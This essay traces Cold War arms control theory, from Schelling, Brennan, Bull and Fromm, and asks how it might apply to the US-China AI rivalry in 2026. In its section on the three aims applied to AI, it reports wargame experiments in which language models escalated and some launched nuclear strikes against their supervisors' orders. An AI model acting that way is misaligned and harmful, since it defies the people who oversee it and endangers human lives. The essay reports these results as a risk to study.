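# Arms control theory as cooperation between military adversaries, applied to AI

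## Nuclear deterrence, stability and the AI rivalry: the basic ideas

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. It need not reduce the number of weapons. American strategists worked out the theory around 1960 with the Soviet Union in mind. Some analysts now want to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China compete for commercial and military advantage. The theory's vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy, and the argument over AI is hard to follow without knowing those terms.

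### First strike and second strike

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an enemy who has not yet used nuclear weapons, usually aimed at destroying those weapons before they can be launched. A second strike is the retaliation. Suppose that country B has 100 missiles, and that the government of country A thinks no gain would justify 20 missiles landing on its cities. If A could destroy 90 of B's missiles in a first strike, 10 would remain, and A might decide that it could accept the retaliation. If A could destroy only 50, the other 50 would remain, and A would have every reason not to attack. In that case B has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. B starts with 100 missiles in both cases, but A is deterred by the number that would survive.

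When both countries have this capability, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning that each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the Western gunfight to show why this is more stable than it sounds. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so drawing first was an advantage. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first, and each would have less reason to fear that the other was about to.

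A retaliatory force is harder to protect than it looks. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He estimated that even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in very strong shelters, the odds of one of them surviving such an attack would be about one in a million. A retaliatory force must also be safe and affordable to operate in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A weakness at any of these points reduces the 50 missiles in the example.

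Damage limitation is the effort to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do, by destroying them first or by intercepting them. Suppose A builds interceptors that can stop eight missiles. They make little difference if 50 enemy missiles survive, since 42 still land, but if only 10 survive, just two land. The system is therefore far more useful to a country that has struck first, so a rival may see it as preparation for attack. James Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) reports that potential adversaries of the United States have this worry about American missile defences combined with accurate non-nuclear weapons. Still, American supporters of damage limitation wanted it during the Cold War because they believed Moscow would be less inclined to attack Western Europe if it thought the United States could come through a nuclear war relatively unscathed.

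### Crisis stability and arms race stability

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Arms race stability means that neither side stands to gain enough, or fears losing enough, to start a new round of building. American theorists usually call the two together strategic stability, though other governments, including China's, often use that phrase more broadly.

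Larger arsenals can make deterrence more stable. Schelling supposed that the United States needed 100 surviving missiles to punish an attack, and that each Soviet missile had an even chance of destroying one American missile. If the United States had 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would need to fire just over 200. If it had 400, the Soviet Union would have to destroy three quarters of them, which takes two shots at each, or more than 800 missiles. If it had 800, the attack would take three shots at each, or more than 2,400 missiles. An attacker needs about N × log₂(N/100) missiles against a force of N, so the number needed per target rises as the force grows. When both sides have large arsenals, neither government needs to panic over falling slightly behind, and a cheat gains very little by hiding a few extra missiles. Schelling said this picture was greatly simplified, since it assumes,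 for instance, that the attacker fires everything at once without checking which shots hit. He did not offer it as a general argument for arms races.

Mobile missiles, carried on trucks or trains, can improve crisis stability while weakening arms race stability. An attacker cannot easily find them, so their owner can wait out an ambiguous warning without fear of losing them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, a Cold War article on intercontinental missiles, concedes that a mobile Soviet force might make the Soviet Union less quick to fire. It warns, however, that if the Soviet Union added mobile missiles and kept its large force in fixed silos, it would have the silo missiles for an opening salvo and the mobile ones as a secure reserve. American planners facing that combination would have grounds to ask for more weapons of their own. Mobile missiles can also add risk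 during a crisis, since Acton notes that sending them out of their bases raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch and may look like a step towards war.

Acton attributes both kinds of instability to the same fear, acting over different lengths of time. A government that expects a nuclear attack in a crisis may fire within minutes or put its forces on alert within hours. Given months, it can move existing weapons closer to the enemy, and given years, it can build new ones. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the summer before. This appears to have been part of his reason for sending missiles to Cuba. As Acton acknowledges, fear of a first strike has never led a government to use a nuclear weapon, so the evidence for the theory comes mainly from episodes like this one, where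 fear changed what governments did with their forces.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A pre-emptive attack is launched out of fear that the enemy is about to strike, within hours or days. A preventive attack is launched out of fear that the enemy will be stronger later, perhaps over the next ten years, even if there is no immediate threat.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, criticised arms control theory for concentrating on pre-emption. The theory usually compares the result of striking first with the result of striking second, but Jervis pointed out that a government also has to ask how well it will do if there is no war. To illustrate, suppose a government values continued peace at 0, a war it starts at −60, and a war the enemy starts at −100. If it thinks that waiting will bring an enemy attack with probability *p*,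 waiting is worth −100*p*, and striking first looks better only when *p* is above 0.6. If the weapons on both sides are made hard to destroy, so that a war it starts is worth −95, the threshold rises to 0.95, which is the kind of improvement crisis stability is meant to bring. Now suppose the weapons are the original ones, but the government expects its rival to overtake and dominate it, so that peace is worth only −50. The threshold drops to 0.2. If peace were worth less than −60, the government would attack even if it were certain that its rival never would.

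Better-protected weapons also help prevent preventive war, because they make starting any war more damaging for the attacker, but they don't change the bleak forecast that drives it. Jervis doubted that military instability explains much of history. He found it hard to name a war that both sides, immediately after it began, would have called off on the old terms. The First World War is the usual candidate, but historians dispute it. He thought wars came mostly from clashing political interests. He also thought it was hard to see how an enormously destructive war could start unless someone believed it inevitable and preferred to strike first, so the theory still has a real but limited use. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's work, includes other causes of unwanted war, such as accidents, miscalculation and the escalation of a conventional war into a nuclear one.

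### The AI rivalry in December 2026

American companies lead in AI, and on the most recent public measure the best Chinese model that anyone can download is about three months behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index whose scale stays the same over time. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, was first with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. The index excludes models that laboratories in either country keep private, and Raschka's ranking of the models behind the leader includes only Chinese models that can be downloaded.

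Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap in performance scores in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The equivalent figure on Raschka's index in December is about 8 percent. Sayem Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported a forecast in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of American controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Together, these figures describe a lead of months, which could lengthen, and a follower close enough to worry the leader.

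The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a military matter. Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists the uses that interest armed forces: collecting and analysing intelligence, recommending targets, supporting commanders' decisions, steering vehicles and weapons that find targets by themselves, and doing administrative work. Soldiers have already used AI in Ukraine and the Middle East. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The two governments also share some fears, above all about AI influencing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control of those decisions, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

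### How AI differs from a nuclear arsenal

Governments own nuclear missiles and decide how many to build, but private firms make the leading AI models and sell them to the public. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Mehran Gul (2026) counts three US companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. An agreement between the two governments would therefore have to bind firms that compete with one another at home. It would also cover a technology with many peaceful uses, which nuclear missiles don't have. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

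Software is also easy to copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, and Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that anyone can then download and run them. Since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, American officials have been able to run China's best downloadable model on their own machines. Nobody can count the copies or recall them. The most capable American models are closed, which means that customers use them over the internet while the weights stay with the company. The example of an attack that destroys 90 of 100 missiles therefore applies somewhat to closed models, but hardly at all to a model that thousands of strangers already have.

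Military planners can test a missile and know roughly how far it flies and how often it hits. AI abilities are harder to know in advance. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Raschka's measure put it 95 days behind the American frontier. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Xinmei Shen, 2026) reports a British and American study of hacking ability in which the same model scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. This July result does not describe the Chinese models of December, but it shows how poorly a general score can predict a particular dangerous skill. Technical advances surprised nuclear strategists too, but with AI such a surprise can come with any new model. Wohlstetter recalled that the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate, wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small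 enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely; two years later it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry them.

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with the enemy it was arming against. He had in mind weapons that governments owned and could count. Can rivals compete on AI, which differs from those weapons, and still cooperate to keep the competition from causing a war that neither wants?

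## The Cambridge arms control school of 1960 and its break with disarmament

In 1960 a group of strategists, scientists and lawyers, many of them at Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that nuclear rivals could cooperate against the danger of war while they went on competing. Their first joint publication was *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and three books followed in 1961. Later writers call their ideas the Cambridge approach, after the city in Massachusetts where the group met. Its members feared nuclear war as much as campaigners for disarmament did, but most of them doubted that anyone could abolish the two sides' nuclear forces soon and wanted to make them safer.

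### Stalled talks and surprise attack

The United States had offered a series of disarmament plans since the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, say that these proposals produced no tangible results, mainly because the Soviet Union objected to inspections that Western governments thought essential. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, blames both governments. In Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), he writes that Moscow and Washington both proposed general and complete disarmament, and that each deliberately put the steps in an order the other would reject.

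In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva on a narrower problem, how to prevent surprise attack. The talks failed, but the subject changed how some of the Americans thought. Schelling explained in Daedalus why it did not belong under disarmament, where governments still listed it. Guarding against surprise attack means protecting the missiles on both sides, because fear of losing them could lead either government to fire first. Such measures preserve nuclear forces, so they were hard to present as a step towards eliminating those forces. Schelling hoped the armed services might support the measures for the same reason.

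By May 1961 the idea had reached general readers. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Arms Control in a Cold War* called it a "middle road" between mutual deterrence, which was unstable, and general disarmament, which needed either complete trust between the great powers or an agency strong enough to enforce the rules on them. Neither condition was likely to be met soon.

### Two projects in one city

Discussion groups on arms limitation had met around Boston for about two years and had found very little in print to read. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT laboratory director who advised the White House on science, thought the reason was that few people had done serious work on the subject, not secrecy, since military secrets often leaked to newspapers. Late in 1959 Gerald Holton, the editor of Daedalus, decided that there was finally enough material for a special issue. Wiesner chaired the editorial board,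 and Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, served as guest editor. On May 20 and 21, 1960, most of the authors met privately with about forty other specialists, including Wohlstetter, to argue over the drafts. Several authors then rewrote their essays substantially.

The issue came out that fall with twenty essays. Its contributors included the physicist Edward Teller, the future secretary of state Henry Kissinger, Senator Hubert Humphrey, and Herman Kahn, who studied the effects of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation. Holton had chosen them to represent American points of view, partly because any treaty would have to satisfy the US Senate. He saved foreign readers' comments for the following issue.

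The Academy's other project was a summer study, also in Cambridge. Several people took part in both the study and the Daedalus issue. Krepon's *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) lists Brennan, Schelling and Wiesner among the study's participants, along with the physicists Hans Bethe, Bernard Feld and Victor Weisskopf, the international lawyer Louis Sohn, and Morton Halperin, a young scholar whom Schelling had brought to Harvard. The participants left a volume of seminar notes, rough calculations and short papers that few people have seen.

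Two of the 1961 books came out of this work. Brennan edited a larger collection of essays, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*. Halperin pressed Schelling to help him write a short general account, which became *Strategy and Arms Control*. Hedley Bull, an Australian teaching in London, wrote the third book, *The Control of the Arms Race*. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*, President John F. Kennedy called the Daedalus issue the "Bible" on the subject. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser.

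### What enemies have in common

Brennan began by noting that since 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union had both armed heavily, and both had become less able to guarantee their own survival. At the end of the Second World War, no country could do the United States serious damage. In 1959 a committee of Congress considered a hypothetical attack with 263 bombs that would have killed about 50 million Americans. The Soviet Union faced a similar danger from American forces. Wiesner thought that each country was running an arms race with itself, because neither could stay ahead for long and every new weapon soon became a threat to the country that had developed it.

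Schelling explained the point using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one player wins the other loses. In his 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control*, he treated military preparations, and even war, as nonzero-sum because both countries can lose at once. Even enemies can therefore make bargains that leave both better off, and he gave examples in his Daedalus essay. Each side could give up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack if the other did the same. Both would gain from fewer false alarms and from making it harder for a third country to draw them into a war. They could also save money by agreeing to skip purchases that would cancel each other out.

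These bargains did not require trust. Schelling thought they might be easier to reach if both governments admitted their distrust, since pretending to trust each other would stop them thinking clearly about what they had in common. Ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages, drunk from the same glass and even exchanged spies, so that each had reliable information about the other.

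Brennan saw that the argument would fail if one side had already decided on war. A Soviet government committed to preventive war would sign an agreement only to improve its chances, and he thought the United States should then consider doubling or tripling its defence budget. He judged that Soviet leaders had made no such decision, because they ran a peace campaign among their own people and had never rehearsed the evacuation of their largest cities, which foreign diplomats and tourists would have noticed. He admitted that this evidence was not conclusive. But he pointed out that a disarmament agreement would provide a warning, because a country that had cut its forces and then broke the agreement would need months or years to rebuild them, and its rival could use that time.

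### Kinds of weapons and numbers of weapons

Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist who had written for Daedalus, described the usual explanation for why war could be likely even if neither government wanted it. In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, Pool (1961) called poorly protected first-strike weapons "the villains of the piece" in the writings of the time, because they invite a pre-emptive attack.

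Schelling concluded that a missile that can hit a city but cannot destroy an enemy missile is, in one sense, safer than a more accurate missile that could spare the city. The less accurate missile can punish an attack but gives its owner little reason to start one. Many people found this conclusion repellent. Schelling compared two forces of the less accurate missiles to an exchange of hostages. He even thought it an open question whether to welcome a ban on "dirty" bombs, which spread a great deal of radioactive fallout. Fallout kills too slowly to help an attacker much in preventing retaliation, but it makes retaliation more frightening.

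Schelling did not think that experts could settle the matter by sorting weapons into safe and dangerous ones. A reconnaissance satellite might warn of an attack or help to aim one. A missile submarine is hard to find, which makes it good for retaliation, but it can also approach the enemy's coast and fire with little warning. Judgements about which weapons are safe may also change before negotiations end. He imagined governments banning an accurate guidance system and then learning that mobile missiles, which they wanted because they were hard to destroy, could not work well without it. A single measure also usually favours one side. A package of several measures is more likely to balance out, but it takes longer to analyse and negotiate.

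Schelling cared more about the kinds of weapons each side had than about their number, and he did not think fewer was always better. Five hidden missiles would hardly matter between large arsenals but would double a force of five. For this reason, he expected countries to be nervous in a nearly disarmed world. He also thought any new arms race might be more violent because it started from so low a level. He believed Americans had stayed calm when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 because they already had enough weapons to feel safe.

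Members of the summer study discussed how an arms race might slow down without reductions. If each side aims to destroy the other's weapons, every new missile gives the other side another target, and the race may have no natural end. A government that wants only to be able to retaliate can stop when enough of its missiles would survive an attack. Schelling suggested that agreeing to seek only the ability to retaliate might matter more than agreeing on an ideal number of missiles. He also thought it would help if each side had good information about the other's forces. If each felt secure as long as its enemy had no more than twice as many missiles, and each knew the other's total, both could stop at a modest level. Without that knowledge, each might build without limit to avoid falling too far behind.

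### Cooperation without a treaty

In 1960 the only arms control agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union had both formally accepted was a promise to keep forces and weapons out of Antarctica, which Brennan considered rather insubstantial. Schelling thought the two countries cooperated much more than this. Neither side jammed the other's military communications or harassed its nuclear forces, and bombers on patrol stayed on their own sides of certain lines. No treaty set these lines. Each side behaved in a way that the other could recognise, and continued as long as the other did the same.

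Schelling found the best example in nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped their tests in late 1958 without a signed agreement or any right of inspection, and each knew that if it resumed, the other would probably follow. Schelling counted this as arms control, though he would not guess how long it would last. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States did so within weeks. The threat of a matching response had helped hold the restraint in place for almost three years, but a restraint that depends on the other side's example can end quickly.

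Schelling believed that unwritten limits have to be simple. Two enemies who cannot discuss the details are more likely to settle on "no tests" than on a rule about the size and altitude of tests, and more likely to settle on "no nuclear weapons" than on a rule about which targets they may hit. In a small war, they can recognise limits such as a coastline, or the difference between sending equipment to an ally and sending soldiers. He counted such limits as arms control, even when enemies observed them during a war. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, offered the summer study a somewhat different argument. He noted that the law against disorderly conduct works better because it is vague, and thought a country could create a norm just by acting on it consistently, since others might in time treat it as binding.

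With either approach, an adversary could still misread the motive. If the United States bought more missile submarines because they were less vulnerable, Soviet planners might see only more missiles. Schelling advised choosing patrol routes and equipment that were visibly meant to help the submarines survive an attack, not launch a surprise one, and explaining the reasoning openly in ordinary budget debates at home. Brennan hoped that Americans could persuade Soviet officials to share their views on stability, but added that Americans would first have to work out those views in more detail. Some of their colleagues wanted to reserve the term "arms control" for explicit agreements. Brennan replied that he could not then find a place for unilateral measures that another country later copied.

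### Three aims that conflict

Schelling and Halperin's book, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk, gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit "the scope and violence of war in the event it occurs." They also wrote that arms control and military strategy should have substantially the same aims, so a measure that weakened a country's security would also fail as arms control.

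The aims can conflict. Making nuclear war less destructive may make it more likely, because people may fear it less. If the chance of war in a given year is 1 percent and a war would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is one million. If a new policy halves the deaths but raises the chance of war to 3 percent, the expected toll rises to 1.5 million. Jennifer Sims, who has written about the intellectual origins of the Cambridge approach, finds that its members put less weight on limiting damage because they needed the prospect of war to stay horrifying.

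Some measures that could reduce the harm done by a nuclear war, such as civil defence, also risked an arms race or escalation. Kahn had estimated that a very large attack in the late 1960s would kill about 160 million of 180 million Americans if the country had no substantial programme to protect them. Shelters would save lives in a war, but Schelling suspected that the US government avoided building them partly because it feared a new kind of arms race, though he said he was not defending this reluctance. Very small nuclear weapons also posed this problem. Brennan expected that bombs with the force of ten tons of explosive were possible, and they would do far less harm than the Nagasaki bomb, which had the force of about 20,000 tons. But once one side used them to win an advantage, the other could reply with bombs a thousand times as strong.

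Saving money can also conflict with preventing war. Concrete shelters for missiles, secure communications and inspectors all cost money, and Brennan thought that arms control would probably cost more than the policies it replaced, but he was willing to accept the expense for a less dangerous world. Larsen and Wirtz report that most security analysts have also put the prevention of war first. That ranking helps to decide between the aims when they conflict, but it does not settle how many extra deaths, or how much extra money, a given reduction in the risk of war would justify.

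### What the disarmers believed

The most prominent disarmer was Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, the year after he published *The Arms Race*. He wanted all countries to disarm together, under a stronger United Nations, and he thought that if war had become an anachronism, armaments had too. Others were willing for one country to disarm first. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made their case in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Schelling's essay.

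Fromm wanted the United States to begin with steps that involved some risk but could not cripple it. He took the method from the psychologist Charles Osgood. The government would choose steps that the Soviet Union could easily match, announce and explain each one in advance, and carry it out without waiting for a promise in return. Fromm's suggestions included stopping nuclear tests, withdrawing from some military bases, cutting troop numbers and ending the rearmament of Germany. He hoped the Soviet Union would respond and that larger steps would eventually lead both sides to complete disarmament.

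Fromm also argued for complete disarmament by one side alone, though he conceded that neither country was likely to do it soon. He thought a nuclear war would destroy the freedoms that people claimed to be defending. Even if deterrence prevented war, he argued, living under constant threat of destruction would make people frightened and callous, and in time they would lose those freedoms anyway. He believed that the main danger of war came from mutual fear, so a country that gave up its weapons would remove the other's chief reason to attack. He did not expect a Soviet invasion, because he thought Soviet leaders were conservative, had no economic need for Western territory, and would find it very hard to govern millions of hostile workers. They might use their military superiority to gain ground in Asia and Africa, but he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war to prevent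 that even if it kept its weapons.

Fromm and the Cambridge strategists agreed that fear could cause a war and that one side could take the first step toward reducing the danger. Brennan explicitly counted gradual unilateral measures as arms control. But Fromm wanted each step to bring the world closer to having no weapons, while Schelling wanted each one to make an attack less likely, even if that meant having more missiles in better shelters. Schelling and Halperin named no final goal, because people could not forget how to make nuclear weapons and would always have to keep the danger under control.

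Brennan and Fromm also disagreed about what military power does when nobody uses it. Brennan observed that the Soviet Union had made all its gains since 1945 without its own forces firing a shot, and thought it expected to achieve further goals by implied threat alone. On this view, a disarmed United States might avoid an invasion but still have to give way repeatedly. Fromm accepted some of that risk because he thought nuclear war was more likely than Soviet domination. Their disagreement therefore depended largely on how long they expected deterrence to last and what they expected Soviet leaders to do if nothing deterred them. Deterrence lasted at least until the end of the Cold War, but nobody tested what Soviet leaders would have done without it.

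Schelling called stabilised deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms, but he accused his critics of a double standard. They said that people could never be wise enough to live with weapons without using them, yet assumed that the same people could abolish all weapons permanently. Brennan made a related point, arguing that abolishing war would require either a change of outlook that nobody knew how to bring about, or international machinery able to settle disputes between the great powers as well as those between Israel and the Arab states, the two Koreas, and France and the Algerians.

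Members of the school disagreed about disarmament. In his foreword to the issue, Wiesner called for an end to the arms race, and he believed that a serious effort could achieve a lasting peace within a lifetime. But Larsen and Wirtz report that many disarmers treated Schelling and Halperin as traitors. The Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) describes how the historian Benjamin Wilson has recently renewed the charge that these scientists hampered disarmament.

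### Hedley Bull and the place of politics

Bull came to arms control through Noel-Baker, who hired him as a research assistant in 1956. His first task was to read the records of the disarmament conferences of the 1930s and see how close the powers had come to agreement. He found that they had stayed far apart, and moved further apart as tension grew in East Asia and Central Europe. The two men stopped working together in 1957. Bull then spent most of a year in the United States, where he met Schelling, and afterwards wrote his book for the Institute for Strategic Studies in London. *Hedley Bull* (Krepon, 2012) lists Schelling and Noel-Baker as members of the study group that discussed the book.

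Bull defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", covering the level, character, deployment and use of weapons. He defined disarmament separately, as the reduction or abolition of weapons. He agreed with Schelling that an arms race might sometimes need to continue in certain fields to keep the balance stable, and credited him for the argument. In a review of Bull's book, Schelling praised its political, historical and moral perspective but found no new ideas in it.

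Schelling and Halperin differed from Bull mainly over politics. Schelling wrote in Daedalus that military technology was a main determinant of the likelihood of war, and he later recalled that he and Halperin had deliberately left political questions out of their book to concentrate on the military ones. Bull thought that arms races usually begin with political conflicts and die down when the conflicts do. He expected no system of arms control to start, or to last, unless certain political conditions held. Jervis took a similar view thirty years later when he doubted that unstable weapons explained much of history. Bull did not go that far, since he accepted that some weapons and deployments make a decision for war more likely, and Krepon reads his conclusions as an echo of Schelling and Halperin's. A government reading Schelling and Halperin might hope that good technical design would keep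 an agreement in force through a political crisis, while Bull warned that such design could not bind the future will of states.

Bull's aims also differed from Schelling and Halperin's. According to Larsen and Wirtz, Bull wanted arms control to improve international security, free resources that would otherwise go to weapons, and stop preparations for war because they were morally wrong. Schelling and Halperin's list leaves out the moral aim and includes reducing the violence of a war that has already begun. Bull did not believe that nuclear weapons should be used as a means of combat, and he supported an agreement that neither side would use them first.

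In a 1967 review of Schelling's next book, he accepted that unwritten agreements existed and mattered a great deal, but complained that Schelling offered only speculation as evidence. He found it hard to recognise American and Soviet behaviour in Schelling's picture of two purposeful governments exchanging signals. The objection is strong, because two countries that avoid the same action may have reached an understanding, or each may have its own reasons. An outsider who sees only the restraint cannot easily tell which, and so may misjudge how much of it would survive a change of government.

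### The missing public

Sims regards the neglect of democratic politics as one of the critical failings of the Cambridge approach, which eventually damaged the theory. She thinks the neglect was understandable, because the public's interest in disarmament was obvious and pressing at the time. The organisers had not ignored the public altogether. Wiesner said the main purpose of the Daedalus issue was to encourage public discussion, since the United States could not accept limits on its forces unless people understood them. Pool wrote an essay on public opinion, and Humphrey wrote one on how the government should organise itself for arms control.

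The weakness Sims describes is more basic and comes from the kind of cooperation that Schelling recommended. He thought it might be nearly impossible to spread an understanding of the arguments even within governments. He wrote that ordinary people, even if they took an interest, would probably lack the information to judge whether further nuclear tests would make the military balance more or less stable. He also accepted that the United States might go on calling for general disarmament in public while it worked for stable deterrence, provided that Soviet officials could tell which message was real. American voters would have had no such help in telling the two apart. A government that has told its voters to expect fewer weapons will find it hard to explain why a safer force needs more money. Schelling saw at least part of the problem, and wrote that it would help if diplomats found the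 courage to bring the formal talks closer to actual military policy.

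## The case for applying arms control theory to AI

Schelling's reasoning applies to any two rivals who can hurt each other and who both want to avoid certain outcomes. Supporters of AI arms control believe that the United States and China are now such rivals. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre reviewed weapons agreements going back to 1868. They wanted governments to look for ways to reduce the risks "even as countries pursue advantages in military AI", and judged the task "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances".

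In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) start from Schelling's point that war is a nonzero-sum game, and argue that arms control reduced past catastrophic risks because adversaries on both sides gained from it. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and they wrote for machine learning researchers. They argue that diplomats and inspectors are unprepared for military AI because nobody has yet fully defined the problems it will create. Arms control therefore needs new methods, and AI researchers must help lead the work of devising them. Their claim about the past is the hardest to prove because nobody can observe a war that an agreement prevented, although treaties did remove whole classes of missile.

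A Hoover Institution essay argues for AI arms control by analogy with the late 1950s and early 1960s. It describes two AI races that almost nothing restrains except money and physical limits. It compares the race among a handful of companies to the illegal drug trade of that period, and the race between two superpowers to the nuclear arms race. The essay proposes "a new détente based on AI arms control", and argues that less competition between the superpowers would also reduce American companies' need to behave like the mafia. It calls for rapid change, but the nuclear rivals moved slowly. They agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and did not limit their missiles until 1972.

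### The three aims applied to AI

The first of Schelling and Halperin's three aims was to avoid a war that neither side wants. A mistake by an AI system might start such a war. If an uncrewed patrol boat misread its radar and turned sharply towards a foreign warship, the warship's captain could not tell the malfunction from an attack. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments agree on how autonomous vessels should behave near other ships and how armed ones should signal before they escalate. Each navy could still write its own software, as long as its boats followed the rules.

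Bad advice from an AI could be as dangerous as a bad manoeuvre by one. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the military or foreign policy leaders of imaginary countries, while another model worked out the consequences. All five tended to escalate, and although they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, most occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear attack. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, and the experiments let models decide to use nuclear weapons, a decision the American and Chinese governments have agreed to leave to humans. But that agreement does not cover the advice those humans receive. The US armed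 forces plan to use AI to interpret information from every service for commanders, and the plan includes links to nuclear command and communications.

If AI-enabled forces fight, agreements could still limit the harm. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that hunt people. Inspectors would struggle to tell an intelligent drone from a simple one, so governments could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. But limits that have to hold during a war are fragile, and mistakes are especially damaging to them. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War trying to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An autonomous weapon that mistook a hospital for a barracks could have the same effect, and its owner might be unable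 to explain what had gone wrong.

The Cambridge strategists worried that making war less terrible might also make it more likely, and the same worry applies to military AI. A government that can send machines in place of soldiers risks fewer of its own people, so it may be more willing to start a small war.

The aim of cutting costs fits AI less well than it fitted missiles, because much AI spending also pays for commercial software and medical research that governments want anyway. Reducing haste is a better aim. Suppose another year of testing would cut the yearly chance that a targeting system fails disastrously from 4 percent to 1 percent. If two rival armed forces both field their systems now, neither gains an advantage, and the chance that at least one system fails in a given year is about 8 percent. If both wait for the extra testing, it is about 2 percent. But a force that waited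 alone would be at a disadvantage for that year, so each needs some confidence that the other is waiting too.

### What earlier attempts suggest

Lamberth and Scharre found that arms control succeeded when governments wanted restraint and were able to achieve it. How much they wanted it depended on a weapon's military value, weighed against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seemed. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet governments have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are more useful. This is discouraging for AI arms control, because many armed forces expect AI to transform warfare.

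Restraint was easier to achieve when the rule was clear, armed forces could avoid breaking it by accident, each side could check on the other, and few countries had to agree. In wartime, a complete ban on a weapon generally lasted better than a rule that allowed it in some circumstances. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to complicated treaties, but only two countries had to agree on them, and the limits applied in peacetime. Legal form made little difference. The fear that the other side would respond in kind mattered more, and James Morrow also found it to be the key to compliance when he studied the laws of war in 48 wars between states.

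New technologies caused particular trouble because governments guessed wrongly about how armed forces would use them. Before the First World War they banned poison gas only when projectiles delivered it, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried at first to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The later ban on blinding lasers avoided such guesses by prohibiting lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, without limiting a laser's power. It was still holding when Lamberth and Scharre wrote.

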